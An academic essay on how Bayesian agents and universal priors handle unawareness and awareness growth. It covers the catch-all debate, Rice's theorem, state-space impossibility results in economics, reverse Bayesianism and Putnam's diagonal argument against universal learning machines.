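| Novel | 0.5 | Novel | 0.5 |
| Poems | 0.3 | Poems | 0.3 |
| Other | 0.2 | Stories | 0.15 |
| | | Other still | 0.05 |

She might instead have learned that poems can be in prose as well as verse, or that books come in paperback and hardback. Everyone agrees that these discoveries split possibilities she already had. Learning about short stories seems different, because a book of stories is neither of the things she had in mind. De Canson thinks this discovery also splits a possibility she already had, the catch-all.

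### Why the catch-all has to be there

De Canson calls Bayesians orthodox if they hold that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, that agents should learn by Bayes's rule, and that the algebra's top proposition, Ω, stands for what is necessary. Philosophers disagree about whether this means logically necessary, metaphysically necessary or knowable by reason alone, but learning about a literary genre doesn't change Ω on any of these readings. "The book is a novel or poems" is not necessary, so Ω includes possibilities outside it. An algebra that contains a proposition also contains its negation, so the receiver's algebra includes "other" from the start.

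Most writers instead include a catch-all so that the theorist has something to split if the agent later makes a discovery. De Canson objects that this makes a description of the receiver's present beliefs depend on an event that may never happen. On the orthodox argument, "other" belongs in her algebra even if she never hears of short stories.

Shimony's catch-all has had a bad reputation since Salmon attacked it. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), the philosopher Richard Bradley asks on what basis we could give it a probability when we know nothing about the prospects we are unaware of. De Canson reconstructs the charge as an argument: we cannot say what a catch-all's content is, so we cannot tell how it bears on the evidence, so we cannot give it a probability, and a theory that needs such propositions should be rejected.

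De Canson replies that one can know a lot about a proposition without knowing its content. Suppose the receiver's friend loves experimental literature. The receiver then has good reason to think the book is something less ordinary than a novel or poems, and she may find "other" easier to assess than "novel". Similarly, a physicist who knows that many successful theories later collapsed, as Henri Poincaré described in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), may be confident that nobody has formulated the true theory.

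It is also hard to say what makes a catch-all unintelligible. If understanding a proposition means being able to list all its instances, nobody understands "novel". If it means being able to recognize an instance, the receiver understands "other", since she can tell that a cookbook is neither a novel nor poems. And people entertain many ordinary propositions that they do not understand. If someone with no training in physics hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, they understand those two no better than "something else".

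This refutes the general charge, but it doesn't give Salmon the number he wanted. The receiver knows her friend's taste in books, while an astronomer in 1880 had no comparable knowledge for estimating how probable the failure to find Vulcan would be under an unconceived theory. De Canson grants that some propositions are harder to assess than others, and the astronomer's catch-all is one of the hard ones.

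With the catch-all in place, learning about short stories is the same kind of change as learning about prose poems. The receiver now sees two possibilities where she saw one. If we think of propositions as sets of possible worlds, she used to group the worlds where the book holds stories with those where it holds a play. She gains the ability to tell them apart, but no new worlds. De Canson calls this the refinement view and concludes that awareness growth is a gain in discernment.

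The view has trouble with someone who is convinced that no third genre could exist, because that person has no "other" to split. De Canson treats this as an instance of an older problem, which is that orthodox Bayesianism requires people to know what is necessarily true, and they are often wrong about it.

### The view that the space itself expands

Steele and Stefánsson hold that awareness growth sometimes adds possibilities. They describe a tenant who is deciding whether to keep renting or buy, and has considered only whether her rent will rise. With two options and two things the rent might do, she has four possibilities. Then she realizes that her landlord might sell the apartment, which makes six. Then she hears that interest rates may rise. This matters only if she buys, so the three possibilities in which she buys each split in two, which makes nine.

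In Steele and Stefánsson's model, a possibility assigns "true" or "false" to each basic proposition the agent is aware of. The model leaves out any combination she considers inconsistent. A possibility's length is the number of basic propositions true in it. The landlord's sale gives the tenant more possibilities, but none longer than those she already had. Steele and Stefánsson call this expansion. Interest rates make some of her possibilities longer, since "buy, and the rent rises" becomes "buy, and the rent rises, and interest rates rise". They call this refinement.

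Steele and Stefánsson concede that one could describe the landlord's sale as splitting a catch-all, but they object that the tenant could not have had such a catch-all in mind. To entertain "everything else", she would need some grasp of the whole from which to subtract what she has thought of, and by assumption she cannot articulate part of that whole. Many people also never suspect that they have missed anything. For those who do, Steele and Stefánsson allow a more modest proposition, such as "something I may have left out". Bradley's model has a large algebra of all the possibilities the theorist can conceive of and a smaller one of those the agent is aware of, and the agent assigns probabilities only to possibilities in the smaller one.

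In an earlier paper, *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a filmgoer who has considered only thrillers and comedies, and then realizes that the film could be a drama. In reply, de Canson points out in *On Algebra Relativisation* that if her space of possibilities contains only those two genres, "thriller or comedy" has probability 1. Under standard decision theory, she should then bet her life on it. This is absurd, because someone who can't name a third genre may still think there could be one. De Canson concludes that an agent's algebra should reflect what she takes to be possible, whether or not she can articulate it.

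Steele and Stefánsson could answer that the offer of such a bet would make anyone suspect a gap, and that once they do, the model also includes a catch-all. That seems true, but the filmgoer had reason to doubt that her list was complete before anyone offered her a bet. De Canson's argument therefore seems stronger on what she ought to believe, though Steele and Stefánsson's model still describes well how a decision looks to the person making it.

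### Both views applied to a universal prior

Before the receiver hears of short stories, her probabilities add up to 1 and cover everything the book could be, but she is still unaware of short stories. If the refinement view is right, an agent can cover the whole space of possibilities and still have limited awareness. The containment claim then does not follow from the fact that a universal prior covers every computable hypothesis, because that inference wrongly assumes that an agent is aware of every possibility to which its prior gives positive weight.

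A universal prior distinguishes programs only as strings of bits. A defender of the claim will object that the prior still gives each program its own weight and so leaves nothing to split, whereas the receiver had a single lump called "other". But a librarian whose catalogue lists only shelf numbers can tell any two books apart and still can't find the short stories. Similarly, the programs in which the wrapped book holds stories form a set with a definite total weight, but the agent may not be able to pick that set out. In Bradley's terms, the set belongs to the theorist's large algebra, and it belongs to the agent's smaller one only if the agent can pick it out.

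In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) proposes dividing awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises which propositions it has, then extends its beliefs to the new ones. A universal prior would make the second stage easy, because once the agent has picked out the right programs, their weights determine how probable the new proposition is. But the prior doesn't help the agent pick out those programs.

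The expansion view raises the question of whether a fixed space of bit sequences can expand at all. Learning about short stories adds no sequence to it, and neither does a new instrument, if its readings go into the same stream of bits. The closest thing to a possibility outside the space comes from Solomonoff and Levin's version of the prior, which loses a little probability whenever a program stops producing output. Some theorists interpret the lost probability as the probability that the universe ends. Sterkenburg replies that if bit sequences can encode anything, they should be able to encode that too. So if awareness could grow only by adding new sequences, the awareness of an agent with a universal prior could never grow, and the containment claim would stand.

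But Steele and Stefánsson build their possibilities out of basic propositions that the agent can use in a decision. Suppose all the agent's basic propositions have the form "bit number $n$ is 1", up to some horizon. "The book holds stories" is not one of them, so adding it makes the list longer, and it can also add possibilities. If somebody burns the parcel unopened, the agent may observe the same bits whether the book held stories or poems, so one possibility becomes two. (The containment claim covers only what bears on the agent's observations, so the burned book is not a counterexample to it.) Because some possibilities have become longer, this is a refinement by Steele and Stefánsson's own definition. On both views, then, the awareness of an agent of this kind can grow, and it grows by splitting possibilities.

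### Programs without labels

Some propositions are about the data themselves. Suppose the agent has a camera, and somebody is about to unwrap the book in front of it. "The camera's record of the title page will spell *Stories*" corresponds to a set $A$ of bit strings, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities that the mixture gives to those strings:

$$\xi(A)=\sum_{x\in A}\xi(x).$$

In the earlier toy mixture, the event that exactly two of the first three bits are ones consists of the strings 110, 101 and 011. "Every bit is 1" gives these strings a probability of 0, the fair coin gives them a total of 3/8, and alternation gives 101 a probability of 1. Weighted by 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, these add up to 7/16. We can calculate this without asking what any of the hypotheses is about. A universal mixture assigns a probability to every such event in the same way, including events the agent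 has no word for.

"The book holds stories" is a different kind of proposition, because it is about the world that produces the data. Its probability after the agent has seen $x$ is the share of the current weight that belongs to the right programs:

$$P(S\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w(i)\,\mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of programs in which the book holds stories, and the formula can't be used until someone specifies which programs those are. One program might simulate a room with a parcel in it, down to the ink on the pages. Another might make the same predictions from a compressed table in which nothing corresponds to a book. Neither the program's bits nor its weight settles whether this second program belongs in $S$. To recognize a hypothesis, an agent therefore needs an interpretation, meaning a rule for which programs make the proposition true, and a way to apply that rule.

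### Rice's theorem

Suppose the agent settles on a simple rule and counts every program that at some point outputs the word "stories". No program can apply this rule correctly to every program. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that the same is true of any rule that depends only on what a program computes, and not on how its text is written, as long as some programs satisfy the rule and others don't.

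To prove this, suppose a sorter could tell whether any given program ever outputs "stories". For any program $p$ that outputs nothing, we can write a program $q$ that runs $p$ and then outputs "stories". Since $q$ outputs the word if and only if $p$ finishes, we could find out whether $p$ finishes by giving $q$ to the sorter. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can find this out for every $p$, so no such sorter exists. The same argument works for other properties if $q$ does something else instead of outputting the word. It also works for properties of a program's inner workings, such as whether it ever simulates a book of stories that nobody opens. In that case, $q$ runs $p$ and then simulates the book.

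The theorem still allows an agent to sort many individual programs, and anyone can find out what a program does in its first million steps by running it that far. The agent also doesn't need to sort every program to estimate the total prior weight of those that output the word. To get within 0.001, it can ignore all but a finite number of the heaviest programs, because the rest together weigh less than that. But some of the heaviest may run forever without outputting the word, and the agent may have no way to prove that they never will. It can run all the programs side by side and add up the weights of those that have output the word so far. This total rises toward the true one, but the agent cannot in general tell how large the remaining gap is.

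Rice's theorem is an obstacle for agents that are themselves programs. It need not limit an ideal agent that could calculate the mixture exactly, since no program can do that. The ideal agent would still need the interpretation, though, so the lack of labels is an obstacle for it too.

In practice, an agent can often replace the proposition with an event in the data. It can ask for the probability that the camera will show a certain title page, or that a librarian who looks inside will say "short stories". This replacement is only as reliable as the test. It does not work for the burned book, and it gives the wrong answer if the librarian is lying.

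### Whether good prediction needs labels

Dai (2010) argues in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that an agent that maximizes expected utility using a universal prior could never realize that the prior was wrong. A defender can reply that the agent doesn't need to, because all its beliefs are expectations about its data. If the data fit some strange hypothesis, that hypothesis gains weight and the agent's predictions improve, even if the agent has no name for what it is predicting. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether an artificial agent that approximated Solomonoff's method might do as well as any other we could build, even without what we would consider correct beliefs.

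If the agent's only task is forecasting, the reply succeeds, because the bound on regret does not involve labels. Suppose the agent is reading through the open book, and a program that predicts short stories well has a weight of $2^{-40}$. The agent will lose at most 40 bits more than that program over the whole book. Telling the agent that the book belongs to a genre called the short story would help only as one more piece of data.

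Planning is harder than prediction, although it doesn't need labels either. An ideal agent whose goal is to receive certain bits can in principle compare every course of action by the bits it expects to follow. But the bound on regret covers only what the agent observes, not what it would have observed if it had acted differently. Two programs can make the same predictions for as long as the parcel stays shut, but different predictions about what is inside. While the agent leaves it shut, nothing shifts weight from one program to the other, so the agent's forecasts can be excellent while its estimate of what unwrapping would bring is badly off. Good prediction may also fail to produce good decisions for other reasons. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to prove that AIXI, an agent that plans with a universal prior,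 has the failures commonly attributed to it when the agent is part of the world it acts in.

Labels matter more when the agent has too little time to compare every course of action. A person who learns that the book might be short stories immediately thinks of reading one on the train, because they know what short stories are. An agent that has only a weight attached to a string of bits would have to search through possible actions to find that idea.

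Some goals are not about the agent's own observations. Suppose the receiver plans to post the book, still wrapped, to a nephew abroad who loves stories and hates poems, and she will never hear whether he liked it. She cares about what the parcel contains, so she can assign a value to a program only if she can tell what the parcel contains in that program.

Communication raises a similar difficulty. An agent that predicts speech well can predict what a well-informed friend would say about the parcel and say the same thing. This is good enough for many purposes, but the agent is then reporting its forecast of what the friend would say, including her mistakes. If its own programs imply that she is wrong, it can tell her so only by connecting those programs with the words she uses.

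This kind of unawareness may do the most harm when an agent makes commitments. Macé and colleagues point out that an agent that commits earlier has had less time to think, and is more likely to discover later a consideration that would have changed its plan. They worry that an advanced AI system might make a catastrophic commitment because it had not conceived of, for example, certain attitudes toward fairness. A universal prior gives weight to programs in which other parties have those attitudes, and an ideal agent that cared only about its observations would take the attitudes into account without naming them.

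An agent that has to state its commitments in terms it understands is in a different position. Suppose that before unwrapping the book, the receiver promises her brother that he can have it if it is poems and that otherwise she will keep it. The promise covers every case, including short stories, which fall under "otherwise". She then unwraps the book and finds a collection of short stories. She has no interest in them, but it turns out that her brother reads mostly short stories.

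## A watchdog that stays silent: how economists define unawareness

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night, and the watchdog does nothing. Sherlock Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor, but Dr. Watson infers nothing because it never occurs to him to ask why the dog was quiet. Geanakoplos quotes their exchange as an epigraph to *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (2021, first circulated in 1989) and remarks that most people in an economy are more like Watson than Holmes.

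Geanakoplos's own example is the ozone layer. Suppose a decaying ozone layer would give off gamma rays. Scientists who detected the rays would investigate and discover the decay. If there were no rays, they might never think to look for them, so they would remain unsure about the ozone layer even though the absence of rays shows that it is intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives an example with the same structure, about Holmes, Watson and a dog that barks at every intruder. If the dog barked, Watson would know that somebody had broken in, but when it stays silent he doesn't conclude that nobody has.

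The woman with the wrapped book lacked the concept of a short story, whereas Watson knows what dogs and intruders are and only fails to think of a question. Economists have tried to describe both kinds of failure with the same mathematics, and their first attempts ran into an impossibility theorem that also applies to universal priors.

### Knowledge and unawareness as sets of states

A state space $\Omega$ is a set of complete descriptions of how things might be. Watson's has two states: $a$, in which an intruder came, and $b$, in which nobody did. An event is a set of states, so "there was an intruder" is the event $\{a\}$. We write $\neg E$ for the states outside $E$.

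In state $a$ the dog barks, and Watson considers only $a$ possible. In state $b$ the dog is silent, and he considers both states possible. An agent knows an event $E$ if $E$ includes every state she considers possible, and $K(E)$ is the set of states in which she knows $E$. For Watson, $K(\{a\})=\{a\}$, $K(\{b\})=\varnothing$ and $K(\Omega)=\Omega$.

On a silent night, Watson does not know that there was an intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it. The event that he doesn't know it is $\neg K(\{a\})=\{b\}$, and he never knows $\{b\}$. In 1994 the economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini used this double ignorance to define unawareness:

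$$U(E)=\neg K(E)\cap \neg K\neg K(E).$$

By this definition, $U(\{a\})=\{b\}$, so Watson is unaware of the possible intruder exactly when the dog is silent. The definition goes wrong when we ask whether he is aware of his own unawareness. That unawareness is the event $\{b\}$, so we need to find $U(\{b\})$. Watson never knows $\{b\}$, and because this is true in both states, he always knows that he doesn't know it. So $U(\{b\})$ is empty. When the dog is silent, then, Watson hasn't thought of an intruder, yet he is aware that an intruder is what he hasn't thought of.

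### The impossibility theorem

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, found the same problem in a version with three states, where a cat also howls at intruding dogs. They also proved that changing the definition of unawareness would not help. Their theorem covers any rule $U$ that assigns to each event $E$ a set of states in which the agent is unaware of $E$, provided that $U$ meets the first three of these conditions. The fourth concerns only knowledge.

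1. Plausibility: $U(E)\subseteq \neg K(E)\cap\neg K\neg K(E)$. If you are unaware of something, you don't know it, and you don't know that you don't know it. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS in this sense. If somebody had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, but the question would also have made her aware of it.
2. KU-introspection: $K(U(E))=\varnothing$. You may know that you have overlooked something, but you never know which particular thing you have overlooked.
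3. AU-introspection: $U(E)\subseteq U(U(E))$. If you are unaware of something, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.
4. Necessitation: $K(\Omega)=\Omega$. You always know what is true in every state, such as that there either was or was not an intruder.

Suppose that in some state $\omega$ the agent is unaware of $E$. The proof takes four lines.

1. By AU-introspection, $\omega$ is in $U(U(E))$.
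2. By plausibility, applied to the event $U(E)$, $\omega$ is in $\neg K\neg K(U(E))$.
3. By KU-introspection, $K(U(E))$ is empty, so $\neg K(U(E))$ is all of $\Omega$, and $\omega$ is in $\neg K(\Omega)$.
4. By necessitation, $\neg K(\Omega)$ is empty, so there is no such $\omega$.

If Watson has overlooked the intruder, he can't have any thoughts about having overlooked it. In particular, he can't know the fact "I don't know that I have overlooked an intruder". But nobody ever knows that they have overlooked a specific thing, so this fact is true in every state, and Watson is supposed to know whatever is true in every state. All four conditions can therefore hold only if he never overlooks anything.

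Necessitation is the obvious condition to give up. Dekel and colleagues construct a three-state example without it, in which an agent is unaware of some events but knows others. They object that this agent can be aware of a proposition without knowing that the proposition implies itself. If we require only that the agent know this about every proposition she is aware of, the result is almost as bad as before, because an agent who is unaware of one event is then unaware of every event and knows nothing.

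### What follows for a universal prior

To apply the theorem to a universal prior, let the states be infinite sequences of bits, and say that the agent knows an event when she gives it probability 1. After $t$ observations,

$$K_t(E)=\{\omega : \xi(E\mid \omega_1\ldots\omega_t)=1\}.$$

The whole space has probability 1 whatever the agent observes, so necessitation holds. For Solomonoff and Levin's version, the space must also include sequences that stop. An agent with a universal prior is therefore unaware of nothing, if unawareness has to meet the other three conditions.

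This is the conclusion of the containment claim, but the proof is too general. It uses the fact that the whole space has probability 1, and it doesn't depend on which hypotheses have positive weight. By the same proof, the earlier toy mixture of three hypotheses about a string of bits is unaware of nothing. So is the chess beginner, if we model her beliefs as probabilities over all possible records of games, even if she gives probability zero to every record with a capture *en passant*. The containment claim was supposed to distinguish universal priors from priors with gaps, but the theorem applies to both.

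Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions. One is that every proposition is either true or false in every state. The states then serve as both the modeller's descriptions of how the world might be and the agent's own. But if an agent has never thought of an intruder, its descriptions should be less complete than the modeller's, and "there was an intruder" should be neither true nor false in them. The other is that an agent's attitude to a proposition depends only on the set of states in which it is true. "The file is 1,001 bits long" and "the file is 7 × 11 × 13 bits long" are true in the same states, so under this assumption anyone aware of one would have to be aware of the other.

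With a universal prior, the sequences of bits are the modeller's descriptions. The containment claim was meant to establish that they are also the agent's, through its premise that an agent is aware of whatever its prior gives positive weight. The theorem assumes this, so it can't support the premise. The assumption is reasonable for an ideal agent that calculates the mixture exactly and cares only about its data. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, describes a betting test. An agent who gives an event probability zero would bet everything she owns against it, whereas an agent who is unaware of it acts as if neither the event nor its opposite could happen. An ideal universal agent could put a price on a bet about any event in its data, so it would count as aware of all of them.

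Some theorists think the theorem shows less than others have claimed. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that a single state space can represent at least two of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the single space and weakens necessitation instead. That change is hard to make to a prior, because a probability distribution gives the whole space probability 1 by definition.

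### Two models that allow unawareness

Computer scientists and economists have mostly responded by giving up one of the two assumptions. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, compares their models using the example of a firm being sold. Its shares are worth 100 dollars. The owner knows a lawsuit might reduce this by 20 dollars, but has never thought of a possible innovation that would add 20. The potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Neither knows whether the event they have in mind will happen, and each knows the other has not thought of it.

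If the buyer offers 100 dollars a share, both should be pleased. The owner thinks the shares are worth 80 or 100, and the buyer thinks they are worth 100 or 120.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published the first formal model of awareness in 1988. Their model uses a single space, which in this example has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit or no lawsuit and innovation or no innovation. The model also lists the sentences each person is aware of. The owner's list has every sentence built from "the lawsuit happens", and the buyer's has every sentence built from "the innovation happens". A person implicitly knows whatever is true in all the states they consider possible, and explicitly knows it only if it is also on their list. "The innovation either happens or doesn't" is true in all four states, so the owner knows it implicitly but not explicitly. He explicitly knows that the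 lawsuit either happens or doesn't, which is true in the same four states. Awareness here depends on the sentence as well as the set of states where it is true, so the theorem does not apply to explicit knowledge.

Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to make sense of, and compares it to Isaac Newton announcing that he knows the theory of relativity but is not aware of it. He thinks economists should care about knowledge that can guide a person's choices. The same objection applies to the weight that a universal prior gave general relativity in 1859, unless the agent is ideal, because that weight does guide an ideal agent's choices.

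*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several state spaces instead of lists of sentences. The richest space has the same four states. Two spaces sit below it, each with two states. In one, the states differ only in whether the lawsuit happens, and in the other, only in whether the innovation happens. The bottom space has a single state and can describe neither event. The four spaces form a lattice, ordered by how much each can express. Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer one, found by deleting whatever the poorer space cannot express.

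Whatever the true state, the owner considers only the two states in the lawsuit space possible. "The innovation happens" is neither true nor false there, so he is unaware of it. In both of those states, what the buyer considers possible lies in the bottom space, so the owner knows that the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit. One advantage of the lattice is that it contains each person's own view of the situation. The owner could study the lawsuit space and the bottom space without learning anything new, but he would learn about the innovation if he saw Fagin and Halpern's four states.

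### The modeller's space and Watson's

Now suppose a modeller has a universal prior and Watson does not. For every night on record, one bit shows whether an intruder came and another shows whether the dog barked. Suppose that, after a long record, the universal prior gives these probabilities for tonight:

| | Dog barks | Dog is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0.80 |

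If the dog is silent, the modeller and Holmes lower their probability of an intruder from 0.2 to 0.02/0.82, or about 0.024. Watson's probability stays at 0.2.

With awareness sets, the modeller would keep all four combinations as states and give Watson a list of sentences for silent nights that includes some about intruders but none about barking. The list alone does not reproduce his mistake. Watson can still think about intruders, so if his information rules out the two barking states, his probability for an intruder falls to 0.024, as Holmes's does. The modeller has to add separately that Watson rules out nothing on silent nights.

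In a lattice, the modeller would place a smaller space below the first, with only the states "intruder" and "nobody". Watson's probability for an intruder is then 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2. It stays at 0.2 on a silent night because this space has no event of silence to update on. If the dog barks, his awareness expands to the larger space and he correctly concludes that somebody came. *Unawareness of Theorems* also uses several spaces to isolate mistakes that otherwise rational agents make because they are unaware of a theorem. Watson is unaware of the theorem that an intruder would probably have made the dog bark.

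In both models, the universal prior belongs to the modeller, who can use it to calculate what Watson would believe if he asked the right question. Including the prior in the model does not prompt Watson to ask that question. The size of the modeller's space also affects whether Watson could ever run out of questions. *Epistemic Horizon Minority Games* (2026) proves that on a finite lattice, awareness that never shrinks must eventually stop growing. The proof doesn't apply to a universal space, where there are always more patterns in the data to distinguish.

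### Reverse Bayesianism and its counterexamples

Neither of these models tells an agent what to believe once her awareness has grown. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, defend the rule that the food inspector followed, which keeps the old possibilities in the same ratio. Suppose you give a cold, rainy day probability 0.4 and a cold, snowy day 0.1, and then realize that it might be misty instead. If you give mist a probability of $\delta$, the old possibilities shrink to

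$$P^{+}(A)=(1-\delta)\,P(A).$$

With $\delta=0.2$, the probability of cold rain falls to 0.32 and that of cold snow to 0.08, so rain is still four times as probable as snow. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, explain the name "reverse Bayesianism". If you later learned there would be no mist, Bayes's rule would raise the probability of cold rain from 0.32 back to 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, so becoming aware of mist is like running Bayes's rule backward. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine $\delta$. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, extend it to discoveries that also rule out something the agent had thought possible.

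*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) gives two examples that are hard to reconcile with the rule. In the first, you are staying at a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and give probability 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob, the only tenant you have thought of. Then you realize there might be another tenant. It seems natural to take probability equally from the landlord and Bob, which might leave 0.4 for each and 0.2 for the other tenant. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

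In the second example, somebody is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge should take its probability from the lion alone. Yet "landlord", "tenant" and "Bob" began with the same probabilities and logical relations as "heads", "tails" and "lion", so no rule that depends only on your old probabilities can give the right answer in both examples.

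A prior that covered everything from the start can explain the difference. Suppose it gives 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to another tenant. If you leave out the other tenant and rescale, you get your original 0.5 and 0.5. Guerdjikova and Quiggin call this restricted awareness. For the coin, suppose the prior gives 0.5 to heads, 0.4 to a lion and 0.1 to Stonehenge. If you left out Stonehenge and rescaled, you would give heads 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. You started with 0.5 because you had merged the two designs into "tails", which they call coarse awareness.

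So a universal prior's own ratios do not change when awareness grows, because nothing has been added to the prior. Your ratios may change, and how they change depends on which part of the full space your old words stood for, which the weights of the programs don't determine. Roussos separates revising an agent's propositions from extending her beliefs because of cases like Mahtani's.

Mahtani goes further and suggests that you had some attitude to the other tenant all along. If you had stayed with Bob and his landlord many times, you would be astonished to discover another tenant, but on a first visit to what looks like shared housing you would be only mildly surprised. The difference is hard to explain if you had no attitude to the possibility in either case. On one version of this view, you had a probability for it, which you would reveal if offered a bet. Mahtani acknowledges that this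 view implies you were aware of the possibility after all, at least in many of the usual examples, and so comes close to the containment claim. But the evidence for the view is how people would react, and Mahtani does not extend it to radically new concepts. The weight of a program in a universal prior is no evidence that a person would react or bet in these ways.

Steele and Stefánsson give a different kind of counterexample, in which the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. You are going to a foreign-language film that you think is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. Then you realize that the difficulty of the language will matter to you. You know that the cinema's owner likes simple things, and you associate simple language with thrillers. You might therefore give simple language a probability of 0.9, and a thriller a probability of 0.7 if the language is simple and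 0.3 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, nearly twice that of a comedy.

They also consider a weaker rule, which keeps only your probabilities conditional on what you used to take for granted. This works for physicists who learn of special relativity. They can keep their old opinions about the speed of light on the supposition that Newton was right, while changing their overall opinions about it. The rule fails in the film example because the possibilities you had in mind already covered every case, so your probability for thrillers would have to stay at 0.5.

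A complete prior that agreed with these figures would have given thrillers 0.66 from the start. Leaving out difficult language gives 0.7 and merging it with simple language gives 0.66, so neither yields your original 0.5. That number was a mistake, because you had not used what you knew about the owner. Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent could avoid inheriting such mistakes by choosing a new prior whenever its awareness grows, for example one that favors simple hypotheses, although they expect this to be computationally intractable in many cases.

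Schipper's 2025 paper shows that reverse Bayesianism can also fail when an agent has slight doubts about her prior. Suppose she is 99 percent confident in a prior that gives $p$ probability 1/2, and 1 percent confident in one that gives it 2/3, and she acts on whichever prior she considers most probable. She then becomes aware of a new proposition $q$ and must extend her priors to cover it. If she divides the 99 percent equally among 100 possible extensions of the first prior, each gets 0.99 percent. If she considers only one extension of the second, it keeps the full 1 percent and becomes the most probable, so her odds on $p$ jump from even to 2 to 1, although she has learned nothing about $p$. An agent that averages over its priors, as a universal mixture does, would give $p$ a probability of about 0.502 both before and after becoming aware of $q$.

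## The sequence built to defeat a predictor: why no usable prior contains everything

A modeller can put a universal prior into a model without calculating with it. But an agent that predicts with one needs a procedure that takes the data so far and, after a finite number of steps, gives a probability for the next bit. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no such procedure can learn every computable pattern. Any prior that an agent can run therefore leaves out some computable hypotheses, possibly very simple ones.

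Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define a "degree of confirmation", a number measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam's *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic* (1963) argues that no such definition can do as well as a reasonably good judge of evidence does without one. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), separates two conditions in the argument that each seem reasonable, though no method meets both. The first is that, for any computable sequence of bits, the method must from some point on always give the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. The second is that the method must be computable.

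### How to build the sequence

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* gives a short version of the proof, which constructs, for any computable predictor, a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. The probabilities the predictor first gives to 0 and 1 add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than 1/2. The sequence starts with a bit whose probability is no more than 1/2, and each later bit is chosen in the same way, using the predictor's probabilities given the bits so far. A program can generate this infinite sequence by running the predictor and applying the rule at each step, so the sequence is a computable pattern. But the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern.

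Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the eighteenth century, is a good predictor to try this on. If $s$ of the first $n$ bits are ones, the rule gives the next bit a probability of being 1 of

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

When the rule gives both bits a probability of 1/2, let the sequence continue with 0.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit of the sequence |
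|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The sequence 010101... has an obvious pattern, but Laplace's rule loses about 1,005 bits over its first 1,000 bits, slightly more than a predictor that gives each bit probability 1/2. A program that predicts the alternation loses nothing. Laplace's rule is equivalent to an equally weighted mixture of coins of every possible bias. It therefore covers infinitely many hypotheses, but each of them gives a sequence the same probability however its bits are ordered.

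The alternating pattern cannot be in the mixture, even with a tiny weight. If it had a weight of one in a million, dominance would require the predictor to give every opening stretch of the pattern a probability of at least one in a million. But each bit at least halves the probability, so after 20 bits it is already below that. The same reasoning excludes any other positive weight. So every computable predictor gives zero weight to at least one computable hypothesis.

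Adding the missing pattern to the predictor produces a new predictor, which another sequence can defeat. Suppose the new predictor starts with a probability of 1/2 that the bits alternate, beginning with 0, and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. It gives a first bit of 1 a probability of only 1/4, so the sequence built against it begins with 1. This rules out the alternating hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule, so the sequence continues 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Adding that pattern too would produce a third predictor, which yet another sequence would defeat.

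Some computable predictors give probabilities that we can compute to any number of decimal places, but no program can always tell whether such a number is exactly 1/2. The argument still works if we choose a bit whose probability is at most 0.51. Even if a predictor has predicted the first million bits well, we can choose every later bit against it, and the whole sequence is still computable.

These patterns are fairly simple, since the program for one is the predictor plus an instruction to output whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. If the predictor takes 10,000 bits to write and the instruction takes 100, the pattern has a weight of at least about $2^{-10{,}100}$ in the ideal universal prior. By the regret bound, an agent that could use that prior would lose at most about 10,100 bits in total, however long the pattern continued, while the predictor loses at least one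 bit at every step.

### Leaning the right way without confidence

Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* examines how much a computable predictor has to miss. If learning a pattern means becoming confident of the correct next bit, the patterns the predictor can learn must all be on some list that a single program can produce. A theorem that Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum published in 1975 then implies that some fixed limit on running time, perhaps an enormous one, covers all of them. The predictor cannot learn patterns that take longer than that to compute, however much data it sees.

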